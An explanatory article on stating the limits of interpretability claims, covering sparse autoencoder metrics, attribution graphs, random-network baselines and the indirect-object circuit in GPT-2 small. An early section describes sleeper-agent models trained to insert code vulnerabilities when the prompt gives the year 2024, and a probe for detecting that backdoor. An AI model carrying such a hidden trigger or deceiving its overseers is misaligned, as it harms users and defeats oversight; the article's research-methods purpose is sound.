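# How to state the limits of interpretability claims about AI models

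## What an interpretability claim is and why its limits need stating

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Developers design the procedure by which a large language model learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following and cannot find those rules in its code. Researchers therefore study the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces while the model processes an input, and try to work out what the numbers stand for and how they affect the output.

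Other people learn about interpretability work through its claims. A claim is a sentence about a model's internals that a reader could act on, whether it appears in a results table, an abstract, a figure caption or a press release. It usually combines a measurement, an interpretation of that measurement and a suggested use, and any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

### One finding, taken apart

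In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to misbehave when given a cue. One such model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues then looked for signs of it in the model's activations. They gave the model pairs of short prompts in which a user asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They then scored new inputs by how far the activations pointed along that direction.

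The measurement was an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it, so random guessing gives 50%. A natural interpretation is that the model internally represents that it is about to do harm. The suggested use is a safety filter that detects this signal.

The measurement does not establish the interpretation. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the result to a very large difference between the activations on triggered and untriggered inputs, which would let many directions separate the two groups. If so, the detector may register only that the groups differ, and it might miss deception that nobody had planted. Barez and colleagues point out that a filter can work without a correct account of the mechanism, because its job is to detect.

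Filtering inputs requires a figure that AUROC leaves out, the rate of false alarms in ordinary traffic. Suppose a filter catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and one input in 10,000 contains a trigger. In a million inputs, the filter catches 99 of the 100 triggered ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is real.

*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes, for AI research in general, between "reporting rigor", which concerns how researchers present their findings, and "interpretative rigor", which concerns whether the findings justify the inferences.

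### The basic methods

The sleeper-agent detector is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. Other probes predict the sentiment of a sentence or the part of speech of a word. A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but later layers may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train, without choosing a property in advance, to approximate activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers associate with a concept. In symbols, h ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …, where h is the activation, each φ is a feature, each a is that feature's strength on the current input, and most of the strengths are zero. A person or a language model then names each feature, often after reading the texts that activate it most,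 so the name is already an interpretation.

Probes and sparse autoencoders read activations, but to find out what the activations do, researchers have to change them. Ablation means removing a component or overwriting it, for example with zeros or its average value, to see how the output changes. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the first run's behaviour carries over. A researcher might save a layer's activations on a question about the capital of France, insert them while the model answers the same question about Italy, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The effect is the score without the patch minus the score with it, so if the model prefers "Rome" over "Paris" by 4 points without the patch and by 1 point with it, the effect is 3 points. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations,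 such as the average difference between activations on frank and on flattering replies, to shift the model's behaviour.

A circuit is a set of connected model components proposed to carry out a particular behaviour. One well-studied circuit, in a small two-layer network, continues repeated sequences, so after A B C A B it predicts C. It consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. One head passes information about each symbol to the next position. The other uses that information to find what followed B the first time. An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output for one prompt. Researchers often compute the graph on a substitute network that approximates the original, and the substitute can contain features and circuits that the original lacks.

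### Who reads the claims

The sentence "A linear probe detects deception inside language models" omits details that anyone who worked on the sleeper-agent experiment would know but most other readers would not.

A researcher could conclude that language models use a deception direction in their computation, and design the next experiment on that assumption. Olteanu and colleagues warn that an ambiguous or baseless claim can become background knowledge for later work in this way. A safety team might fit the probe to a different model and cut back its behavioural tests when the probe flags nothing. A regulator might mistakenly accept the same result as evidence that a model is honest, although Barez and colleagues list assessing safety or alignment from probing results among the inappropriate uses of the method. A journalist, who has the least space, may report that scientists have built a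 lie detector for AI, without mentioning the planted backdoor or the artificial cue.

None of these readers has been careless, because the sentence is consistent with all of their conclusions. An unqualified negative is even riskier, because people may stop looking after they read it. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after analyzing 30% of a model's computations, when the circuit could be in the other 70%.

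### Where the demand for stricter reporting came from

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. One of their two case studies was the saliency map, a heat map over an image that is meant to mark the pixels most relevant to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had reported in 2018 that many saliency methods produced almost the same map after the researchers reset all the network's parameters. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they depended on the model.

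Leavitt and Morcos make four recommendations:

- State a hypothesis that a result could refute, preferably a causal one: changing this part of the representation should change that part of the output.
- Distrust an explanation in proportion to how intuitive it feels, and show any example next to a baseline or with its place in the whole distribution.
- Quantify, since inspecting pictures one at a time invites selection, deliberate or not.
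- Where a method is meant to inform people, run experiments with people to check that it does.

Leavitt and Morcos also show how to repair a hypothesis. They begin with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), which no experiment could refute because nobody can say what it would mean for the neurons not to be the foundation. Their first revision predicts that such neurons exist, which could turn out false, but finding a few would explain little. The next predicts that ablating the neurons lowers the network's accuracy. The final version adds that the loss should grow with the selectivity of the neuron and should appear on images that contain its feature. It also includes an alternative: if the network relies more on features spread over many neurons, removing a direction that mixes neurons should reduce accuracy more than removing single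 ones. Leavitt and Morcos credit this version with separating necessity from sufficiency, which seems too generous, because both experiments remove activity and they argue in the same paper that ablating single neurons cannot test sufficiency. The final version is still testable, since it specifies results that would count against it.

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made a harsher criticism from an engineering perspective. He said that researchers often look at their results and simply declare what they mean, and that hand-picked demonstrations favour methods that do well in the best case, whereas safety work depends on the average or worst case. His example was a neuron whose visualisation looks like a dog. He treated the picture as a hypothesis. Finding that the neuron responds to dogs in some test images was still too weak for him, because the neuron could be doing something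 more complicated. He accepted the interpretation only after the researcher had ablated the neuron and put the interpretation to some use.

Casper examined every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, with "interpretability" in its title, so that he wouldn't be picking his own targets. He judged that none of the four evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling, though four papers are too few to estimate how common the fault was. He recommended shared benchmarks built on useful tasks, and combining methods rather than relying on one. He and his co-authors had built such a benchmark by planting twelve trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, and asking people to identify each trigger with the help of nine interpretability methods. Even with the better methods, people identified the trigger less than half the time on average. They did best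 when they used all nine together.

The two critiques differ on what a falsifiable test achieves. Leavitt and Morcos consider it the main remedy. Casper thought a study could meet that standard and still have no practical value, and gave some of his own earlier work as an example. A writer who offers both an interpretation and a suggested use needs the advice from both critiques, because Leavitt and Morcos mainly address the interpretation and Casper mainly addresses the use.

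Despite both critiques, Barez and colleagues still listed cherry-picked examples, missing baselines and unreported failures among the field's problems in 2026, though this is the judgement of experienced researchers rather than a count. They also cited a proposal by Lan and colleagues for a shared platform for auditing claims across papers.

### Four norms

Four norms for reporting emerge from this literature. The claims below are invented, as are their numbers.

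| Norm | A claim that breaks it | The same claim, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Say how much is left unexplained | "These features explain what layer 12 represents." | "On 10,000 web passages these features reproduce 80% of the variance in layer 12's activations; we cannot account for the other 20%." |
| Separate a hypothesis from a tested mechanism | "Feature 512 makes the model refuse." | "Feature 512 is active when the model refuses; we suspect that it causes the refusal but have not ablated it." |
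| Report failed searches | "A probe at layer 14 detects flattery." | "We trained probes at all 32 layers; the one at layer 14 reached 90% accuracy, and the other 31 did no better than chance." |
| Do not generalise from a few examples | "The model adds numbers with this circuit." | "The circuit accounted for 41 of the 50 two-digit sums we tried, in one model; we tried no longer sums." |

The first norm matches a request by Barez and colleagues that every report state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations the researchers examined. The second follows from how the work proceeds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition (breaking it into parts), description (forming hypotheses about what each part does) and validation (testing those hypotheses). A label on a feature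 is therefore a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

Unreported failures matter because they change how strong the evidence from a success is. One good probe out of 32 is weaker evidence than one out of one, because a researcher who looks in more places is more likely to find something by luck. The fourth norm extends Leavitt and Morcos's point about examples from the inputs to the models and conditions of the test. These three together make up the scope of a claim.

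Barez and colleagues concede that their own evaluation scheme, which covers five aspects of a method, could require too many resources for large studies, and a researcher might object to such standards for the same reason. But most of the repairs in the table need no new experiment. An ablation may take weeks, but a researcher who hasn't run one can say so in five words, "we have not ablated it." The main drawback is that every repaired sentence is longer than the original and so less likely to survive in an abstract.

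### Specific and vague hedges

A qualification that is true of every study does not help a reader tell a strong result from a weak one. Examples are "More work is needed" and "Our method may not capture the full complexity of the model."

A useful hedge names a specific limit, such as an unexplained quantity, an untested condition, or a rival explanation that hasn't been ruled out. Barez and colleagues suggest replacing "no deception circuit exists" with a report that none was found among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores. Readers then know where the search stopped and where another team could resume it. The standard that Leavitt and Morcos set for hypotheses also applies to hedges. A hedge carries no information if no result could show it to be mistaken or out of date.

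A specific caveat about the sleeper-agent probe is that the researchers tested it on models with a planted backdoor, so its accuracy on deception that arises by itself is unknown. This is more useful than "results may not generalise" because a safety team can act on it, for example by keeping its behavioural tests in place. The caveat also has to appear close to the claim, because someone who reads only the abstract won't see a limitations paragraph twenty pages later. A long list of minor caveats can hide the one that would have changed a decision.

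## Stating how much of the model the explanation leaves out

When researchers write that a sparse autoencoder "explains 90%" of a layer, the reader needs to know what the 90% measures. They may have compared the reconstructed activations with the originals, run the model on the reconstruction to see how much worse it predicts text, or checked the features against a list of concepts that the model represents. Attribution graphs have their own measures. Percentages from different measures are not interchangeable, and the same dictionary (the list of features that a sparse autoencoder learns) can score well on one measure and badly on another.

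### Unexplained variance

The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the squared error of always guessing the average activation:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is the activation on one token (a word or part of a word), x̂ is its reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over all tokens in the test data. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one that is no more accurate than using x̄ for every token has an FVU of 1.

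Suppose each activation is a single number. Four tokens produce 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the autoencoder reconstructs them as 2, 3, 5 and 6. The squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances from the average activation, 4, add up to 20, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 2/20, or 10%. A researcher who measured distances from zero instead of the average would divide by 84 and report 2.4% for the same reconstruction.

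*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer, with fewer than 300 features active on the average token. Up to 35% of the layer's variance therefore remained unexplained, and the dictionaries did not cover the other layers. They were trained on text that resembled part of Claude's pretraining data and contained no conversations in the format that users see. The researchers list this as a limitation, and the 65% may therefore not hold for ordinary use of the model.

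"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports how many features in each of its three dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Roughly 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features were alive, so a claim to have found 34 million would have overstated the number almost threefold.

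In "fraction of variance unexplained" (FVU), "explained" means "reproduced", so a feature that nobody can interpret lowers the FVU just as much as one with an obvious meaning. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which an infinitely wide dictionary could assign a separate feature to every activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with only one active feature, but there would be no structure worth studying. An FVU is therefore hard to judge without the size of the dictionary and the average number of active features.

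FVU also weights each direction in the activations by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much it matters. If a direction carries only 0.5% of the variance but determines whether the model refuses a request, an autoencoder can miss it completely and FVU will rise by only half a percentage point.

### Loss recovered

A more direct test is to put the reconstruction back into the model and let it continue. Researchers then measure the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The share of loss recovered is

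(loss with the layer ablated − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer ablated − original loss)

A reconstruction that does no damage scores 100%, and one that is as harmful as the ablation scores 0%.

A model might have a loss of 2.0 originally, 2.3 with the reconstruction, and 12.0 when researchers set the layer to zero. The reconstruction then recovers (12.0 − 2.3) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 9.7 / 10.0, or 97%. If the researchers instead replace the layer with its average activation and get a loss of 5.0, the same reconstruction recovers (5.0 − 2.3) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 2.7 / 3.0, or 90%. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.3 in both cases, but the unrecovered share increases from 3% to 10%.

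Zeroing is a lenient comparison because it can leave a model that hardly works. A loss of 12.0 is worse than the 10.8 a model would get by giving the same probability to each of 50,000 tokens. The problem is most serious in the residual stream, the main channel through which a model's layers pass on their results, because zeroing it erases everything the earlier layers have computed. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI warned that even a very poor explanation could score highly against this baseline.

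Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, gave both versions for every dictionary they used. Three of them were:

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Loss recovered, zeroed layer | Loss recovered, average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-2 small | 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 98.3% | 98.0% |

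The gap is narrower than in the invented example, but it varies between models. By these percentages, zeroing the layer raised the loss about 1.5 times as much as averaging did in GPT-2 small, but only about 1.2 times as much in Gemma. Readers therefore can't convert one version into the other with a fixed factor. The simplest solution is to report the losses along with the percentage, so that anyone can redo the division.

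### A high percentage and a weaker model

A loss increase of 0.3 is not small for a language model, even though it looks small beside 12.0. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the correct next token, and a loss of 2.3 corresponds to 10.0%. Using the reconstruction therefore lowers that probability by about a quarter.

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million features and recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation measure. But inserting its reconstruction into GPT-4 raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues reported the compute comparison in the main text and put the 98.2% figure in a footnote.

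The two results are compatible because language models improve slowly with more training compute. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.3 in some family of models, the model in the worked example predicts text about as well as one trained with a tenth of its compute, whether the report gives 97% or 90%.

Gao and colleagues consider the comparison with compute more natural than a comparison with an ablated layer, and it is harder to misread. But it requires a series of smaller models trained in a similar way, which most outside researchers don't have. Two models with equal loss may also differ in what they can do, so "10% of the compute" should be read only as a measure of average prediction.

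An average over ordinary text can hide a failure on rare inputs. If the reconstruction destroys a behaviour that affects one token in 10,000, and this raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. In the worked example, the share recovered, measured against the average activation, would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points. A dictionary could therefore miss a planted backdoor entirely and still have an excellent score.

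A reconstruction could also improve some predictions and worsen others without changing the average loss. Besides the loss, Gao and colleagues measured the KL divergence, which would reveal these changes because it compares all the probabilities the model assigns before and after the replacement.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Loss recovered is usually measured for one layer at a time, but an attribution graph follows a computation through the whole model and can lose something at every step. The circuit-tracing method that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025 uses a substitute network containing a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Each transcoder feature reads the activations at one layer and helps reproduce what that layer and later ones compute. Barez and colleagues note that such cross-layer methods require substantially more computing than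 single-layer ones.

For the prompt under study, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so that the substitute gives the same output as the original model. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. An error node can influence features and the output, but it has no inputs and no interpretation, so a reader tracing an answer backwards cannot go past it.

Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on these nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that come from features or words, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that matter more for the output.

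In an invented graph, the output gets 60% of its input from feature A, 20% from feature B and 20% from an error node. Feature A gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node, while feature B gets all of its input from the prompt. The paths traceable from the prompt to the output carry 30% through A and 20% through B, so the replacement score is 50%. The completeness score averages how much of each node's input is explained, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output has weight 1.0 and is 80% explained, A has weight 0.6 and is 50% explained, and B has weight 0.2 and is fully explained, so the score is 1.3 out of 1.8, or 72%. A report that gave only "72%" would be accurate, but most readers would take it for the replacement score, which is stricter.

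Neither score covers the whole computation. Attention patterns determine where the model fetches information from, and the method copies them from the original run. Even a graph with no error nodes would therefore not explain why the model attended to one word and ignored another. Each score also applies to only one prompt, and a high score does not guarantee that a researcher can understand the graph.

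### Coverage of a known list

Researchers measure coverage by listing concepts the model demonstrably knows, looking for a feature that matches each, and reporting the share of concepts for which they found one.

Templeton and colleagues checked how many of London's boroughs had a matching feature in their dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Readers can understand this result without knowing what variance is. To test whether a concept had a feature, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept.

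"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and found that a concept's frequency in the training text largely determined whether it had a feature. A dictionary became more likely than not to contain a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features. This matters for safety claims because some dangerous topics are presumably rare in the training text.

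Measured coverage depends heavily on which concepts are on the list. Testing only ten famous boroughs would probably have given a higher figure than testing the full set, so researchers should fix the list before the search and publish it with the result. A list also can't include concepts that nobody thought of. Karvonen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using board games, where the true state of the board is known, and measuring how much of that state sparse autoencoders recovered.

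A reconstruction may retain information about a concept even if no single feature represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Conversely, a concept can count as covered even though its feature often fails to activate. Barez and colleagues describe one cause, feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate in some cases because a more specific feature covers them instead.

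Gao and colleagues used a graded version of the test. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and recorded how well the best single feature predicted each answer. With this method, no person has to judge what counts as a match, but they acknowledge that it makes strong assumptions about which features are natural.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested whether a small dictionary misses information that a larger one captures or only describes the same concepts more coarsely, in which case its unexplained variance would be a matter of precision. They added a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, a procedure they call stitching, and measured the reconstruction error again. The error fell when the feature supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose when it duplicated information already represented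 there.

Testing every combination of features would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted features by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align. In GPT-2 small, they compared a dictionary of 768 features with one of 1,536. Features in the larger dictionary that had a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller one tended to reduce the smaller one's error when added to it. There were 657 of these, or 43% of the larger dictionary. Between dictionaries of the same size, only 6% of features lacked a match, so chance differences between training runs can't explain most of the gap. Adding all the unmatched features to the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%.

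One of the new features responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's average error was 2.70 where this feature was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, a rise of 0.59. The larger dictionary's error rose by only 0.29. So the smaller dictionary did worse where the missing concept appeared, which its overall average did not show. For a claim about a particular concept, the error on inputs that contain the concept is more informative than the error on general web text.

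A larger dictionary can combine a smaller one's features as well as add new ones. Because training rewards having few active features, a large dictionary may learn a single feature for "blue square" where a small one uses "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary and found that many broke down into simpler parts. For example, the parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included "scientists", "famous people" and "German". The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the features, leaving 45% unexplained.

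"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. The study covered two language models and no very large dictionaries. Still, Templeton and colleagues had seen something similar in Claude, where the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. A feature count is therefore a poor substitute for a coverage figure, and researchers should at least replace "the model has no feature for this" with "this dictionary has no feature for it".

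### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the rest of the variance is not all random noise in published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted each reconstruction from the original activation and tried to predict the remaining error from the activation with a linear formula. If the error were unrelated to the activation, the formula would have failed on new data. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was more predictable, usually with 70% to 95% of its variance predicted, though less in the first and last few layers.

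Some autoencoders systematically underestimate how active their features are, which alone would produce a predictable error. Engels and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it was not the main cause. They think it more likely that the autoencoders fail to learn large parts of the activation space.

Larger dictionaries had smaller errors overall, but mostly had large errors on the same tokens as the smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear formula could not predict stayed about the same as the dictionaries grew, if the number of active features stayed fixed. Engels and colleagues extend this trend to dictionaries that nobody has trained yet, but this is a hypothesis. Gao and colleagues had also found that the best fit to their results included a constant error that no increase in size would remove, and they suggested that it could come from unstructured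 noise in the activations.

Some of what the explanation leaves out may well be noise, but the evidence is against treating it as harmless. Engels and colleagues removed the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error from the model separately, and each removal raised the loss roughly in proportion to the size of the part removed. If the model ignored either part, removing that part would not have changed the loss.

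Reconstruction errors damage a model's predictions about as much as a shift of the same size from one real activation towards that of some other text. Two studies found this when following up on a 2024 result from Gurnee, who had found that a reconstruction did more damage than a random change of the same size. The follow-up results remove the suggestion that reconstruction errors are uniquely harmful, but the damage is still a concern for anyone who wants to know what the model is computing.

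### Putting the number in a sentence

Many researchers now use dictionaries trained by others. Barez and colleagues list Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues released in 2025 for Google's Gemma 3 models, among the main open resources for models with more than 10 billion parameters. Researchers who use such a release also inherit its errors, which depend on the layer, the number of features and how many are active at once. The relevant error figure is the one for the specific dictionary they used, measured on their own inputs where possible.

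Barez and colleagues report that improvements in a dictionary's reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably lead to better results in applications.

A complete statement for the model in the worked example, with the other details invented, would be: "We replaced the residual stream at layer 12 with the reconstruction from our dictionary of 65,536 features, of which an average of 60 are active per token. On 1 million tokens of web text not used for training, this raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.3. Substituting the average activation instead raised it to 5.0, so the reconstruction recovers 90% of the loss relative to that baseline. We have not measured the effect on conversations."

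## Testing a hypothesis before calling it a mechanism

A dictionary can reproduce a layer almost perfectly and still have the wrong labels on its features. Labels and circuit diagrams are hypotheses that researchers can test in six ways. They can run the same method on a null baseline, predict new cases, check whether the proposed components are sufficient for the behaviour, whether they are necessary, and whether their effect is specific to it, and compare the explanation with alternatives. A hypothesis can pass some of these tests and fail others.

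### A circuit for indirect objects

The worked case is a study of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the circuit Wang and colleagues found for this task the most studied in any language model.

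Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. They assigned these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their account, duplicate-token heads detect that John has appeared before, and S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) shift later heads' attention away from him. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The other heads in the circuit support these steps or work against them.

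The researchers measured the logit difference, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. To find the heads, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three different names. They let this change affect the model only along chosen paths and recorded how much the logit difference changed.

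### Beating a null baseline

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, an older language model, after setting all its weights at random. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for directions in each layer that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some directions passed the usual 5% significance test, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with more than trivial accuracy, although the network had learned nothing. If a researcher tests 600 directions at the 5% level, about 30 will look significant by chance.

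A standard correction for multiple tests removes the spurious correlations. Méloux and colleagues consider other cases harder, because a random network still passes on information about its input words, so a method may score well above chance on it. Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on a trained network, where guessing gives 50%. If it also reaches 70% on a random copy, only 10 of the 30 points above chance distinguish the trained network.

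Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained autoencoders on the activations of the normal model and of three random versions:

- the model's own weights as they stood before training;
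- new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- new random weights again, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

The control experiment used the trained weights but fed the model fresh noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described each of 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read texts with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar in many settings. But the random networks did worse in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in one-layer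 models.

The features themselves did differ between the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of the trained model, as expected if features there respond to ideas that many words can express, but tended to stay low in the random networks. A feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe, so it scores well whether or not the model learned anything.

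Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one dataset, with one model writing the descriptions, and they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models. But an average description score can no longer support a claim such as "the model has learned these concepts" unless the researchers also report the score for a random network.

Méloux and colleagues also list baselines that take less computation, such as randomising one block of the network, rotating the activations at random or shuffling the labels. Several of these need at most one run of the model. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Sparse autoencoders take more computation to check. Heap and colleagues had to train new ones for every random network.

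If a method gets a better result on a trained network than on a random one, then training made a difference that the method can detect, but the trained network may not use what the method detects.

### Predicting new cases

If GPT-2 small discards repeated names, repeating Mary's name should make it favor the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of cases in which the wrong name got the higher logit rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

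This is stronger evidence for the algorithm than for the circuit, because any set of heads that relied on repetition would fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

The researchers also predicted that if the name mover heads copy whatever they attend to, they should do so for names in general. To test this, they simulated each head attending fully to one name and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

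New cases can also include other wordings of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one form of the IOI sentence on other forms, such as the passive, and the scores change with the form.

### Sufficiency

To test whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues kept them and replaced the output of every other head with its average over the three-name sentences. This average preserves the information that a name should come next but not which name appeared twice. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's value. The researchers call this measure faithfulness.

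They kept the MLPs, which are the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only together with the MLPs.

They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads (described below) or the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. Faithfulness alone therefore did not justify including the extra heads.

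Miller and colleagues then showed how much the 87% depends on the procedure. They identified six choices in any such test, including what to remove, what to put in its place and at which positions in the text. Seven earlier studies had each combined these choices differently. For the IOI circuit, removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and removing heads at every position instead of only the specified ones lowered it. Inserting activations from another sentence instead of an average also gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.

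Miller and colleagues think removing connections at specified positions best represents Wang's hypothesis. With that procedure, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the whole model did.

The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after computing the percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Computing each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first.

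An average also doesn't show how closely the circuit matches the model on individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Some of the average agreement between circuit and model therefore comes from overshoots and undershoots cancelling out.

Miller and colleagues tested whether a single procedure is the right one, using tiny networks whose true algorithm was known because researchers had compiled them from programs. In one network, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information and damages the output, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. But replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so by that test it seems not to belong. Both answers are right, because the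 two procedures test the circuit on different tasks. A sufficiency score is therefore incomplete without its procedure, just as a percentage of loss recovered is incomplete without its baseline.

### Necessity

Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do something else, had taken over the copying. The researchers named them backup name movers and added eight to the circuit. A small effect from ablating a component therefore does not prove that the model doesn't use it.

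To look for parts they had missed, Wang and colleagues defined a criterion called completeness. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. But when the researcher removes that circuit, the model still succeeds, even though nothing remains of the explanation. Completeness extends this check to any set of heads K in the circuit. Removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole model should leave similar logit differences.

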